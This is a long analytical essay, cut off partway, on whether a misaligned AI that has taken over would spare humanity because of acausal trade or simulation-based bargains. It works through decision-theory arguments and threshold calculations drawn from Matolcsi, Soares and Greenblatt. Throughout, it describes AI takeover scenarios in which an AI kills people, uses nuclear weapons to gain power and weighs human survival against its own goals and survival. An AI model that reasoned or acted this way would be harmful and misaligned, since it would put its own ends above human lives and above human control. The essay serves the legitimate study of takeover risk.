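# Whether an Updateless AI That Defeated Humanity Would Honour Bargains from Before It Knew It Won

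## The proposed bargain between worlds, and what it means to choose without updating

Acausal trade is an exchange between parties who cannot communicate, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other would do. Some writers on AI risk think that humanity could make such a trade with a misaligned AI that defeats it, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers intended. In other possible worlds humans kept control, and some of those humans would give resources to AIs of this sort, on condition that the AIs would have spared humanity had they won. The victorious AI may not keep its side, because the bargain looked good only before it knew the outcome. Once it knows that it won, the humans in its own world have nothing left to offer it, and leaving them alive uses up matter that it wants for something else.

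Dávid Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) gives specific numbers for the bargain. Suppose humans build a superintelligence that does what they want, and then settle a large part of the universe. Matolcsi proposes that they set aside a small part of it as a reward fund. An AI that takes over and then leaves humans the Earth gets 10 planets, to use as it likes so long as it tortures no one. To qualify, it has to keep anyone from building another dangerous AI, otherwise leave people alone, and rewrite its own code so that humans can live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It may keep the rest of the universe. So an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible (the stock example of a goal that humans do not share) gives up one planet's worth of paperclips in a world where it wins (an AI-win world), and gains ten planets' worth in a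 world where humans win (a human-win world).

Matolcsi says he made up the figure of ten. He would subtract from it for every person the AI killed on its way to power, and he would still give 2 planets to an AI that permanently left some human population alive and free. He also grants that the deal is bad for a total utilitarian, who wants to maximise total welfare, because it gives up several planets in one world to save a single planet in another. He would make the deal because he does not want his friends and their children to be killed.

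In Matolcsi's proposal, humans deliver the reward through simulations. They simulate many societies on the verge of building advanced AI, watch what the AI does after it takes over, and reward the ones that behave well. An AI that really has taken over then cannot be sure that it is not in one of these simulations, and it may spare humans simply because it hopes for the reward. Matolcsi thinks this is basically what people mean by acausal trade in this setting, and that the simulation story is easier to reason about. The two require different motives, though, because an AI that suspects it is in a simulation can spare humans out of ordinary self-interest, while one that is certain it is real and has won needs some other reason.

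Matolcsi traces the idea to Rolf Nelson, who suggested in 2007, on a mailing list called SL4, that humans could deter a rogue AI by promising to simulate it later and to reward or punish the copy. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a related idea called "anthropic capture", which the EA Forum defines as a method of control in which the AI thinks it might be in a simulation and so tries to please its simulators. On the blog where he posted *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson judged his plan's chance of working to be small but not negligible. In a later discussion thread, *How to deter a rogue AI*, one commenter described a direct trade between branches of history, without simulations, in which the AI spares humans where it won and the humans who won elsewhere run its favourite computation.

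Nate Soares, a researcher on AI risk, thinks that people who hope for such a bargain have misread the decision theory they rely on. His 2022 post, *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, concerns "logical" decision theories, the family that includes updateless decision theory. Agents that follow these theories can cooperate with one another where textbook game theory predicts that both sides will betray each other. Soares argues that they cooperate only when it gets them more of what they want, so he rejects the common conclusion that such agents are friendly.

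Soares makes the point with a variant of Newcomb's problem. In the usual version, a predictor puts a million dollars in box A only if it expects you to take that box alone and leave the thousand dollars in box B. An agent that follows logical decision theory takes only box A, and is right to do so as long as the predictor is more than 50.05 percent accurate. In his variant, a being called Omicron sets up the boxes and tells the agent only that it has already chosen whether to fill box A. The same agent now takes both boxes, because the contents of box A no longer depend on its choice. By the same reasoning, an AI owes nothing to makers who released it without any idea whether it would repay them, and it would turn them into paperclips.

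Matolcsi accepts much of this, but objects that Soares argues against weaker proposals, in which humans offer nothing or less than they ask for. An offer of ten planets for one meets Soares's own standard, provided that the humans really would hand over the ten planets and that their doing so depends on how the AI would behave. But the AI gains only if one adds up paperclips over both worlds, since it loses some in the world it is in. Updateless agents differ from others on whether it is rational to count both worlds when they can see which one they are in.

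### Policies and priors

A textbook agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each way the world might be. It updates on an observation by ruling out the possibilities inconsistent with it and scaling up the probabilities of the rest. It then picks the action with the best expected result under the new probabilities.

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, described an agent that chooses without updating. (The *Timeline of decision theory* notes that the post did not yet use the name "updateless decision theory".) He asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S, which receives an input X containing everything the AI remembers and perceives, and must return an output Y. A possible world is a program that runs S somewhere inside it. The agent has a probability for each such program and a utility for each way the program might run. For each possible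 Y, it works out how every program would run if S returned Y on input X, and it chooses the Y with the highest expected utility.

In this procedure, the agent does not set a world's probability to zero when its observations rule that world out. Usually this makes no difference. If a world never presents S with the input X, and nothing in it depends on what S would answer, then that world runs the same way whatever Y is, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The exception is a world with a predictor, where somebody may work out what S would do on seeing X and act on the result, even though X never occurs there. That world stays in the sum, whereas an updating agent would have removed it.

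Wei Dai's first version of updateless decision theory chose an output for each input separately, a flaw he fixed in 2010. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, gives an example. Someone flips a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and they pay nothing if the two answers differ. An agent that decides each case separately may take the $10 if its prior leads it to expect that its counterpart will. The repaired theory has the agent choose a whole policy at once, meaning a rule for what to do after each possible observation. The best policy here is to take $20 either way, so the agent follows it.

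McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the repaired version as a formula. The value of a policy *f* is

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) · U(*E*),

where the sum runs over all the histories *E* that might unfold, M(*f*, *E*) is the probability of that history if the agent's policy is *f*, and U(*E*) is how good the history is by the agent's lights. The agent finds the *f* with the highest value. No observation enters into this calculation, so the agent needs to do it only once. When an observation does arrive, the agent looks up what the winning policy prescribes and does that.

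An updateless agent follows the policy that looks best from a fixed prior, even after it learns that the policy will leave it worse off. It still responds to evidence, as Wei Dai shows with an urn that holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states the probability that the next ball is red, and it scores points for accuracy. The best policy, chosen before any ball is drawn, is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is one half at first, four ninths after one red ball, and three eighths after two. A Bayesian who updated at every draw would give the same numbers. The two kinds of agent behave alike for most purposes.

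### Counterfactual mugging

The standard case comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people's choices and never lies, tells you that it tossed a fair coin and is asking you for $100 because the coin landed tails. Had it landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over the $100 on tails. Your answer has no other consequences, and you will not get another chance at the $10,000.

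An updating agent keeps its money. The coin came up tails, so the probability of heads is now zero, and what remains is a choice between losing $100 and losing nothing. The updateless agent compares two policies from the prior, which gives each side of the coin one half. If it refuses on tails, it gets nothing on either side. If it pays on tails, the expected gain is

−$100 × 0.5 + $10,000 × 0.5 = $4,950.

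So the agent pays, even though it knows the coin landed tails. Wei Dai writes the same puzzle as a short program, with heads and tails exchanged, in which the agent starts with $100. An agent that pays ends with nothing if the coin lands heads and $10,100 if it lands tails, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses keeps its $100 in both cases, so the difference is again $4,950.

The updating agent disagrees with itself over time. According to LessWrong's entry, agents that follow either of the two most common decision theories refuse to pay Omega when the moment comes, although they would have agreed to the deal if asked early enough. Causal decision theory rates an act by what it brings about, and evidential decision theory rates it by what one should expect on learning that one had done it. Given notice, such an agent might bind itself. Nesov imagines a contract with a third party under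 which you forfeit $1,000 if you fail to pay Omega, but in his scenario you hear about the game only after the toss, too late to sign one. The updating agent may still have a reason to pay if it thinks it might be the simulation that Omega is running to make its prediction, because paying could then still earn the prize. Matolcsi's simulated AIs are in much the same position.

People disagree about whether one ought to pay. According to the puzzle's LessWrong entry, Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that most people say yes once they picture Omega making such offers all the time, and Nesov remarked that a slogan popular on the forum, that rationalists should win, could be read as advice to refuse. A reader of Nesov's post offered a more everyday case. Two tickets remain in a $10,000 lottery, and one of them is the winner. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you with his own $100, and it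 loses. Several readers thought you would owe Bob the money. Another pointed out that you will go on living next to Bob, so repaying him is partly an investment, which Nesov had ruled out in the case of Omega.

The argument for paying is strongest as advice about what sort of agent to build or become before the coin is tossed. It is weaker when addressed to someone who has already lost the toss and never promised anything, and people who refuse at that point are not making a mistake in arithmetic. We can ask about the AI without settling this dispute, because an AI could be disposed to pay whether or not philosophers approve, either because its training happened to produce that disposition or because it modified itself to have it. Self-modification is worth taking seriously because, according to LessWrong's entry, an AI that foresees disagreeing with its later self has an incentive to rewrite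 itself to prevent the disagreement.

### From the coin to the takeover

The pieces of Nesov's puzzle correspond to pieces of the AI case as follows.

| Counterfactual mugging | The AI that has won |
|---|---|
| The coin | Who ends up in control |
| Tails, where Omega asks for money | An AI-win world |
| Paying $100 | Sparing humans, at a cost of about one planet |
| Heads, where Omega may pay out | A human-win world |
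| The prize of $10,000 | The 10 planets that humans would give |
| Omega's prediction of your answer on tails | The humans' judgement of what the AI would have done had it won |
| Omega's word that the coin is fair | Nothing |

An updating AI that sees the humans have lost takes the planet. An updateless AI instead follows the policy that was best from its prior. If that prior gives enough weight to worlds where humans win, the best policy is to spare humans after winning, and the AI does so knowing that it has won.

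Some of these rows fit less well than others. Nesov stipulates that Omega predicts without error, whereas the humans who won have to judge how an AI that never got its chance in their world would have acted. If they would hand over the planets whatever the AI was like, they are in the position of Omicron with its two full boxes, and the AI has no reason to give anything up. Matolcsi's scheme uses simulations to make the transfer depend on the AI's conduct. The recipient is different as well. In the puzzle, you would have received the $10,000 yourself if the coin had landed the other way. The winning AI never receives the 10 planets, and it can count them as a gain only if it cares about paperclips in worlds other than its own. The commenter who proposed the swap between branches required that the AI regard distant branches as "real enough to trade for". Many imaginable goals would meet that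 condition, but a goal that concerned only the AI's own surroundings would not.

The last row is the serious one. The $4,950 figure is calculated using a probability of one half for each outcome of the coin toss. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009), posted some months after Nesov's post, discusses where those probabilities come from. Omega said that the coin was fair, so anyone who accepts the story also accepts that prior.

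One reader of Nesov's post invented No-mega, a being as reliable as Omega that gives $10,000 to people who would have *refused* Omega. Suppose you must choose a policy before you know which one you will meet, and the chance of meeting No-mega is *p*. A policy of paying Omega is then worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*, so paying is better only while *p* is below about 33 percent. Another reader pointed out that an updateless agent can't rule out No-mega on the grounds that Omega is the one who turned up, because it is not supposed to use what it has learned since the prior. If it may use the fact that it met Omega, there seems to be no reason it can't also use the fact that the coin landed tails, which makes paying a pure loss. The puzzle's convention settles this by treating everything Omega says as part of the prior, except the result of the toss.

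No such convention covers the AI. It knows that it won, and it probably also knows a great deal about why, such as how hard it was to give an AI the goals its makers intended and how well prepared the humans were. Should it set that knowledge aside, like the result of the toss, or keep it, like the fairness of the coin? In a postscript to his puzzle, Nesov assumes that the coin is deterministic, so that it lands tails in nearly all the branches of a quantum universe in which every possible outcome happens somewhere. You may still have thought the odds were even before you saw the result, but there were hardly any heads branches in which Omega could pay out. An AI might likewise work out, after its victory, that humans had almost no chance from the start. If that conclusion belongs in its prior, human-win worlds get almost no weight and the 10 planets cannot make up for the one. If the prior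 comes from a state of knowledge in which the contest still looked even, sparing humans is worth four and a half planets to the AI on balance, and it should leave them the Earth.

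## How the decision to spare humans turns on the prior

A short calculation shows how much prior weight human-win worlds need before an updateless AI will spare anyone. Suppose there are only two kinds of world, human-win worlds with total prior weight *q* and AI-win worlds with total prior weight 1 − *q*. An AI that wins can either spare humans, which means giving up an amount *c* of resources, or take everything. Humans who win give the AI an amount *y* of resources if they judge that it would have spared them. They may judge wrongly, so let *r* be the chance that they give the AI *y* when its policy is to spare humans, and *f* the chance that they do so when it is not. The AI's utility is linear in resources, which means that a planet is worth the same to it however many it already has and whichever world the planet is in.

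Let *W* be everything the AI controls if it wins and takes the lot. The two policies are then worth

EU(spare) = (1 − *q*)(*W* − *c*) + *q* · *r* · *y*

EU(take everything) = (1 − *q*)*W* + *q* · *f* · *y*.

Subtract the second line from the first and *W* cancels. Sparing is the better policy when

*q*(*r* − *f*)*y* > (1 − *q*)*c*,

or, solved for the prior, when *q* > *c* / (*c* + (*r* − *f*)*y*). One can also read this as a statement about odds. For every human-win world there are (1 − *q*)/*q* AI-win worlds, and what humans pay in that one world has to outweigh the cost of sparing them in all the others.

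An AI that updates on its victory sets *q* to zero. The condition becomes 0 > *c*, which is false for any positive *c*, whatever the value of *y*. Humans could offer ten planets or a whole universe and the AI would still refuse. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that nobody can punish a superintelligence for breaking its word. That argument starts from the AI's position after it has gained power over humans, whereas an updateless AI still uses the *q* from its prior.

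If prediction is perfect, *r* = 1 and *f* = 0. Matolcsi's AI gives up 1 planet and stands to get 10, so it spares humans if 10*q* > 1 − *q*, which means *q* is above 1/11, or about 9 percent.

In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made the same comparison in fractions of a universe. His AI gives up at most one hundred-millionth of the universe it controls and gets one millionth of another universe. It gets a hundred times what it gives up, so the threshold falls to 1/101, just under 1 percent. Greenblatt assumed for simplicity that the two universes had equal measure, which makes *q* one half, far above the threshold, so the AI in his example should accept. He chose a large return for the AI to avoid an argument about whether it was enough, and he thought humans could probably give much less.

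Soares replied to him and accepted the arithmetic in a slightly different form. If humans survive in 1/*X* of reality and offer 1/*Y* of their universe, the offer is worth something to the AI as long as 1/(*X* × *Y*) of a universe is more than the AI would give up by preserving them. This is the same inequality with *q* = 1/*X* and *y* = 1/*Y*, except that it leaves out the factor 1 − *q*, which is close to 1 if humans rarely win.

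The number of simulations does not appear in any of these formulas. Matolcsi had suggested that humans who turn out to have been unlikely to win can compensate by running more simulations, so that an AI unsure of its situation still thinks it is probably in one. Soares answered that this would not sway an AI that cares about how much of reality it gets to shape. Suppose that humans survive in a billionth of reality and simulate the AI a trillion times there. Simulated copies now outnumber real ones by a thousand to one, but the humans still have only a billionth of reality to offer. Matolcsi agreed that an AI that maximises expected utility would be indifferent between a million simulations that each give it ten planets and a single one that gives it ten million. Humans who were unlikely to win therefore have to offer more in total, and *q* does not change.

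Imperfect prediction reduces the part of the payment that depends on the AI's policy from *y* to (*r* − *f*)*y*, which raises both thresholds.

| *r* − *f* | *q* needed on Matolcsi's figures | *q* needed on Greenblatt's figures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 0.5 | 16.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 9.1% |
| 0.01 | 91% | 50% |
| 0 | no value is enough | no value is enough |

One commenter guessed that a young AI would put the chance of humans following through at one half. This corresponds to the second row if humans never reward an AI that would have killed them. The third row describes humans who reward 55 percent of the AIs that would have spared them and 45 percent of the others. In the last row, humans give rewards regardless of the AI's conduct, like Omicron with its boxes. Greenblatt's version has a larger margin, so it can work with much worse prediction. How well either side could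 predict the other is an open question, especially while the AI is still taking over.

Soares also objected that the winning AIs would want different things, some paperclips and others giant gold obelisks, and that surviving humans would have trouble working out what had killed everyone elsewhere. Another commenter imagined 2^100 possible sets of goals, too many for humans to pay ten planets to each. Matolcsi argued in a footnote that humans could instead pick one kind of AI at random and give it the whole payment. If there are *N* equally likely kinds, the paperclip AI has a 1/*N* chance of being picked. It also wins, and has to give up a planet, in only 1/*N* of the worlds where an AI wins, so *N* cancels from both sides of the inequality. Soares conceded the point after a private exchange, provided that an AI cannot tell from its own goals whether it is of a kind that wins more often than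 humans pay for it.

### What sparing humans would cost

An AI that spared humans would probably lose less by giving up the Earth than by delaying its colonisation of space. The fastest way to start colonising might be to turn the whole Earth into a factory for probes, which would leave it uninhabitable. An AI that leaves people alone may therefore have to start later, and a late start puts some galaxies permanently out of reach. *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) defines the event horizon as the distance that light can travel from now until the end of the universe, and explains that only a universe whose expansion accelerates has one. Our universe's expansion is accelerating, so it has an event horizon. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the region that a civilisation could still influence the "affectable universe", and that region loses galaxies every year.

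Matolcsi uses the philosopher Toby Ord's figure that each year of delay puts three galaxies out of reach. If humans still offered ten planets, this loss would ruin the bargain, because three galaxies hold many billions of planets and the AI would have to be almost certain of a human victory to accept. The loss is still tiny as a share of everything within reach, at about one part in five billion a year. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) gives this figure as a reason for humanity not to rush.

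Matolcsi then allows for aliens who are expanding towards us and would claim whatever the AI reaches too late. He reckons the nearest are at least 100 million light years away, because if such civilisations were more common, one of them would already have conquered the Earth. He therefore estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one hundred-millionth of the reachable resources, and he thinks enough people care about their families for humans to offer one ten-millionth. The offer is again ten times the loss, so *q* again has to exceed 1/11, although humans would now be giving up galaxies. He also doubts that the AI would lose a full year, since it might want time to think before launching probes it could lose control of, and it could build its factories on Mars.

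Greenblatt gave lower estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025). He thinks that keeping humans physically alive would probably slow the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and that the AI would lose well under one billionth of the resources it will eventually control. This fits the other figures, since a month's delay would lose the AI one part in 60 billion at Ord's rate, and about one part in 1.2 billion on Matolcsi's more pessimistic assumption about aliens.

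What the humans get depends on how much of its resources the AI uses on them. According to the Redwood Research notes, preserving the Earth's environment would take more than keeping people alive, but probably still less than a billionth of the AI's resources. An AI with only a slight reason to care might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter. Scanning their brains and running them as software might take only a trillionth. Matolcsi wants people to live freely on Earth, so his deal requires the AI to preserve the environment.

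Sparing humans is no longer a small sacrifice if the AI is impatient. If a month's delay wastes a millionth of all the value the AI could get, the one millionth offered in Greenblatt's bargain is worth accepting only if *q* is above one half. The sacrifice can also be large if several AIs are racing to expand and cannot agree to slow down, since the one that stops to protect humans may lose a substantial share of everything to the others. Greenblatt also allows that an AI might have a small reason to keep humans alive and never get round to it, as human organisations often fail to do very cheap things that are nobody's priority.

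All of these estimates assume that the AI's victory is secure. One of Matolcsi's commenters argued that much of what the AI loses by sparing humans comes from the threat they pose to it, because every extra year gives someone time to build a hostile AI. Soares mentions the same motive in *But why would the AI kill us?*. Even a small risk of losing everything is far worse for the AI than a delay. If sparing humans lowers its chance of keeping control by one percentage point, then *c* is a hundredth of a universe, and a millionth of a universe in return is enough only if *q* is above 99.99 percent. A risk of one in a million puts the threshold at one half.

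Greenblatt amended his comment to say that the AI would lose much more than one ten-millionth of its resources by changing how it takes over. Matolcsi expects that an AI which accepts his argument would still use nuclear weapons on the United States if that brought it closer to power, because a better chance at the universe is worth far more to it than the few planets it would lose from its reward. It would have no such reason to attack Papua New Guinea. So a bargain with rewards this small can protect only people whose deaths would not help the AI win.

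In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt guesses that if industrial expansion does not wipe humans out, the takeover itself kills about 25 percent of people in expectation. Counting every cause, he expects about half of all people to die if misaligned AIs take over, with a 25 percent chance of extinction. These guesses already allow for the possibility that the AI cares a little about humans for its own reasons, so they do not measure how well the bargain works.

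### Diminishing returns

The AI in the calculation values its last planet as much as its first. For one with diminishing returns, *u*(*x*) can stand for the value it puts on having *x* planets in a given world. The condition becomes

*q*(*r* − *f*)[*u*(*y*) − *u*(0)] > (1 − *q*)[*u*(*W*) − *u*(*W* − *c*)].

After a victory the AI has nearly everything, so losing one planet hardly matters to it. If humans win, it has nothing, so the first few planets it receives matter a lot. Suppose the universe holds 10^20 planets and the AI's utility is the square root of the number it has. Giving up one planet after a victory then lowers its utility by 0.00000000005, while receiving ten after a defeat raises it by about 3.2. With perfect prediction, accepting Matolcsi's offer raises the AI's expected utility for any *q* above about one in 63 billion.

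This result depends on the AI assessing each world separately and then averaging. If the AI instead has diminishing returns in the total number of paperclips across all worlds, an extra planet adds about the same to the total whichever world it is in, and the threshold goes back to roughly 1/11.

An AI with a bounded goal, such as finishing one large task or ensuring its own survival, is the extreme case. Matolcsi thinks humans could ask such an AI for far more than the Earth. In his scheme, humans guarantee the simulated AI's survival if it hands power to a successor that shares human values. They give it a 50 percent chance of survival if it only spares them, and at most 25 percent if it harms them needlessly. If handing over power, rather than merely sparing humans, adds one percentage point to the risk that a winning AI does not survive, the AI gains by handing over power, and with it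 almost the whole universe, when 0.5*q* > 0.01(1 − *q*), which means when *q* is above about 2 percent.

There is some reason to doubt such a favourable bargain. An AI that has won and wants only its own survival has no use for the promise unless it thinks it may be the simulated AI. An AI willing to give up a universe for so little will also attract other offers. Greenblatt expects these to raise what the AI demands until the deal is no longer a good one, and Matolcsi came to agree that this part of his proposal would probably fail.

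### Rival offers

The AI can sell the Earth to only one buyer, and others may want it. Soares suggests that an AI in some other doomed branch might offer to make paperclips in exchange for staples, and that aliens might want to buy the recorded brain states of dead humans. If so, humans have to beat the best rival offer as well as make up for what the AI loses by sparing them.

Suppose the prior gives 0.2 weight to worlds where humans win, 0.5 to worlds where the AI wins, and 0.3 to worlds run by aliens who want the Earth for their own purposes, and that everyone predicts perfectly. By sparing humans, the AI gives up 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 planets in expectation. The humans' offer of ten planets is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, so without the aliens the AI would accept it. If the aliens offer eight planets, that is worth 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, and the AI accepts their offer instead. Humans would have to offer more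 than twelve planets to outbid them.

A staple-making AI whose utility is linear could not raise the bidding like this. It values one planet's worth of staples in the worlds where the paperclip AI wins at 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 planets, so it will offer at most that much in expectation, which only just makes up for what the paperclip AI would lose. To outbid humans, a buyer has to want the Earth in particular. Matolcsi thinks such buyers are rare, because few others have anything here that they want to protect, whereas many people would give up far more than one planet to save it. Soares is more worried about aliens who want human minds. Greenblatt replied that copying a scanned mind takes almost no resources, so an alien who wants a copy need not compete with anyone who wants the original person to live. This resolves the competition over minds but not over the planet.

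Humans can raise their offer, and with perfect prediction the largest loss they could compensate the AI for is *q*/(1 − *q*) times whatever they give. If *q* is one in a thousand and they give a millionth of their universe, they can compensate for a loss of about a billionth, which is roughly Greenblatt's upper estimate for leaving people alive after a takeover. But they can give at most their whole universe, and if *q* is small enough, even that will not compensate the AI for one planet. One reader of the Redwood Research notes agreed that a small incentive could save humans, but put the chance that trade with branches where humans won would supply it at about 1 percent. The reader expected those branches to be so sparse that they would have very little to bargain with.

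## Chance, history and mathematics as reasons the AI won

How much weight a prior gives to worlds where humans won depends on why the AI won, and on which of those reasons the prior treats as uncertain. The AI might attribute its victory to luck, to the people who built it, or to the difficulty of alignment (giving an AI the goals its makers intend).

Luck here means physical chance. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, each possible outcome happens in its own branch, and the branch's weight is its squared amplitude, which textbooks treat as the probability of that outcome. Suppose the prior contains everything about the world up to some date, but not which branch the AI will end up in. Then *q* is the combined weight of the later branches in which humans win, a physical quantity that doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

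How competent the AI's makers were and how willing governments were to act on a warning are historical facts. They were fixed at some point long before the takeover, and they are the same in every branch that split off after that point. The AI could still have been ignorant of them. One commenter on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* pointed out that no AI can know how intelligent humans are without gathering evidence. If the prior comes from before the AI had that evidence, *q* depends on credence, meaning how strongly a person or an AI without the evidence would believe that the makers were competent.

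The difficulty of alignment for any civilisation like ours is a logical fact. It follows from mathematics and computer science, so it is the same in every branch and would have been the same under any history. Uncertainty about it is called logical uncertainty, and comes only from not having worked out the answer. A prior that leaves this question open also has to get *q* from a credence, because the answer does not vary between branches.

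Suppose there is a 40 percent chance, before anyone has worked out the answer, that a civilisation like ours can align an AI. If it can, the AI's makers are equally likely to be competent or incompetent. Competent makers succeed in 90 percent of branches, and incompetent makers succeed in one branch in a million. If such a civilisation cannot align an AI, humans lose in every branch.

| What the AI knows after winning | *q* if only chance is open | *q* if chance and history are open | *q* if all three are open |
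|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment was within reach, but its makers were incompetent | 0.000001 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Alignment was out of reach | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |

An AI accepts Matolcsi's offer of ten planets for one only if *q* is above about 0.09. An AI whose makers were incompetent accepts the offer if it sets aside what it knows about them. An AI that knows alignment was out of reach accepts only if it sets that knowledge aside too. Setting aside more knowledge doesn't always help humans, though. In the top row, *q* falls from 0.45 to 0.18 when the AI also sets aside its knowledge that alignment was achievable.

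### Soares's 75 coincidences

Soares distinguished credence from branch weight in a comment that Matolcsi's post quotes, and he defended the distinction in the discussion underneath. He wrote that someone who gives humanity a 20 percent chance of survival need not think that humanity survives in 20 percent of branches. He guessed that the outcome is "grossly overdetermined", so that nearly all branches from the present go the same way, but we don't yet know which way.

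A person might, for instance, be unsure whether alignment is so easy that civilisation will succeed despite its mistakes or so hard that civilisation is nowhere near ready. If they give the easy case a 20 percent chance, and expect humanity to survive in nearly every branch of the easy case and almost none of the hard case, they should put the chance of survival at about 20 percent. But an AI that wins is almost certainly in the hard case, where the surviving branches that might reward it have hardly any weight.

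To show how little such survivors' offers would be worth to the AI, Soares imagined that humanity is 75 even-odds quantum coincidences away from victory. Each coincidence halves the weight of the branches still on course to survive, so the survivors end up with a weight of one in 2^75, or about one in 4 × 10^22. An AI whose utility is linear in matter multiplies whatever they offer by that weight. Ord's figures for the galaxies lost each year imply that about 15 billion galaxies are within reach. If each has a hundred billion stars, the survivors own 1.5 × 10^21 stars, which together are worth about a twenty-fifth of one star to the AI.

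However, a star is not quite the right measure of what the AI would need in return. The Earth has only about three millionths of the Sun's mass, so a twenty-fifth of a star would still compensate the AI for the planet's matter, but it would fall far short of compensating for a delay in colonising space. In the same discussion, Greenblatt estimated that an AI would need something like a billionth or a ten-millionth of all resources in return for not killing people. Survivors who give everything they own can provide even a billionth only if they are at most about 30 coincidences from victory. So the bargain can fail even if Soares's figure is far too pessimistic.

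### Whether the weight could be that low

Matolcsi found a weight of one in 2^75 hard to believe for any period as long as five years, because the world seemed to him too chaotic. Nuclear weapons might hit Taiwan and chip development might stop, while the president of El Salvador might hear a good pitch for designer babies and legalise the experiments. Many such events could affect whether alignment is solved without changing any fact of computer science, and a weight that small would mean they had almost no chance of leading to a solution.

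He also asked why Soares worked on AI safety instead of buying malaria bednets if the result was already fixed. Soares answered that determinism is no reason to give up. Someone who doesn't know whether their deterministic universe will survive still has reason to try to save it.

Matolcsi then argued more precisely that quantum fluctuations determined whether Soares or some less gifted sibling was born. If all the fluctuations of the past fifty years change the chance of success by at most one in 2^75, then Soares's existence and life's work cannot have changed it by more than that. Soares agreed that chance can change who is born over fifty years, and said his claim was much more plausible over years than over decades.

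Greenblatt supposed that the chance of an AI takeover would be one in 10 billion higher if Soares had never existed. About one bit of quantum randomness 35 years earlier could have decided whether someone like him was born, so one bit can change the chance of takeover by that much. That is nearly four trillion times more than one in 2^75, and 74 bits are left. Going back only ten years, Greenblatt allowed about ten bits to alter the weather or some other small thing so that Soares avoids an illness and works one more week. One week out of a twenty-year career changes the chance by about one in 10 trillion, which is still far more than one in 2^75.

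Matolcsi added that branches differ in this way even over a single year. He thought it hard to argue that the yearly chance of an important researcher dying, falling seriously ill or losing their career to a scandal was below 0.1 percent. Slightly more safety work gets done in branches where this doesn't happen.

These replies show that anyone who thinks safety work is worthwhile must consider at least one case possible in which survival has more than a negligible branch weight. But the winning AI is in a particular case, which may not be one of those. Greenblatt said his argument was a bit messy because he had averaged over logical facts that would make Soares's work either very helpful or no help at all, when what matters is the work's effect on the branches.

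This averaging can hide large differences between cases, as a made-up example shows. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the contest is close, with humans winning in half the branches and one career shifting that share by one in a billion. In the other 90 percent, humans have almost no hope, and the branches where they survive have a total weight of one in 2^100. The average effect of a career is then one in 10 billion, the figure Greenblatt assumed. Yet about 95 percent of the AI's chance of winning comes from the hopeless case, where humans survive in too few branches to compensate it. If the AI's prior leaves open which case it is in, *q* is 0.05, which is too low for Matolcsi's offer of ten planets to work but high enough for Greenblatt's larger offer.

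Soares's answer was close to this. Discussing worlds in which Earth is doomed, he granted that in some he considers plausible, fewer than 75 quantum events separate the present from success, and that those worlds are the ones that make his choices meaningful. Matolcsi was willing to settle for a branch weight of one in a billion. He noted that safety work would still be worthwhile at that level, but that humans would struggle to compensate an AI for a year's delay.

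### Whom the figure describes

Part of the disagreement came from a misunderstanding. Soares had spoken of branches that split off at the "last minute", which Matolcsi first took to mean the last sixty seconds. Soares later explained that the 75 was only the threshold for buying a star, not an estimate of anyone's chances. When he said that survival was obviously less likely than one in 2^75, he meant for people who have already seen the sky darken and heard the AI's self-replicating factories coming towards them. Almost no branch that splits off after that point contains survivors.

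Soares's best guess was that, for people alive in 2024, saving a doomed Earth would still take more than 75 well-chosen quantum events, though he had not thought about it in detail and expected that an argument could change his mind. He suggested, as a very rough rule, that it takes about as many bits as specifying an aligned AI to people who know what we know. He thought 75 would very likely be enough if the events started fifty years earlier, since so many different people could have been born. The bargain would still not be worthwhile for the AI, because even a weight of one in 2^60, which is tens of thousands of times higher than one in 2^75, is about a billion times too low to make up for a loss of one billionth.

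Going further back also changes who the survivors are. Those whose branch split off recently remember us, or are us by most people's standards, but there are very few of them. Survivors whose branch split off long ago may have far more weight, but Soares pointed out that they also have far more lost populations to rescue. He also thinks people are very particular about who counts as the same person. A friend of his who lost a quantum coin toss for a treat was sad that somebody else would get to eat it.

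Matolcsi replied that only the ratio of saved worlds to failed ones matters. Distant survivors have more failed worlds to help but also more saved worlds to share the work, and the odds *q*/(1 − *q*) already include both.

Matolcsi also saw no reason to measure *q* from the present. A human civilisation that split from ours 200 years ago would do just as well, provided it was similar enough that his writing the proposal is evidence that its people would think of it too. Much of what is now settled history, such as who was born and who runs the AI companies, was still a matter of chance 200 years ago. He would therefore simulate some civilisations that are less coordinated and less prepared than the humans who won. An AI that found its makers incompetent would then have to consider that it might be in a simulation run by more competent people. But if alignment is too hard for every civilisation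 like ours, nearly all the branches of the last 200 years fail, whatever date *q* is measured from.

### Whether survivors can find the real AIs

Another argument from Soares would have made *q* much smaller than the survivors' branch weight. Survivors who want to help a fallen civilisation have to work out which civilisations fell. He compared the real branches to thin, wiggly curves on a disk. Picking only points that lie on the curves is much harder than picking a plausible-looking point on the disk. If survivors spread the resources they offer over every civilisation that might have existed, most of those resources go to AIs that exist in no branch of appreciable weight.

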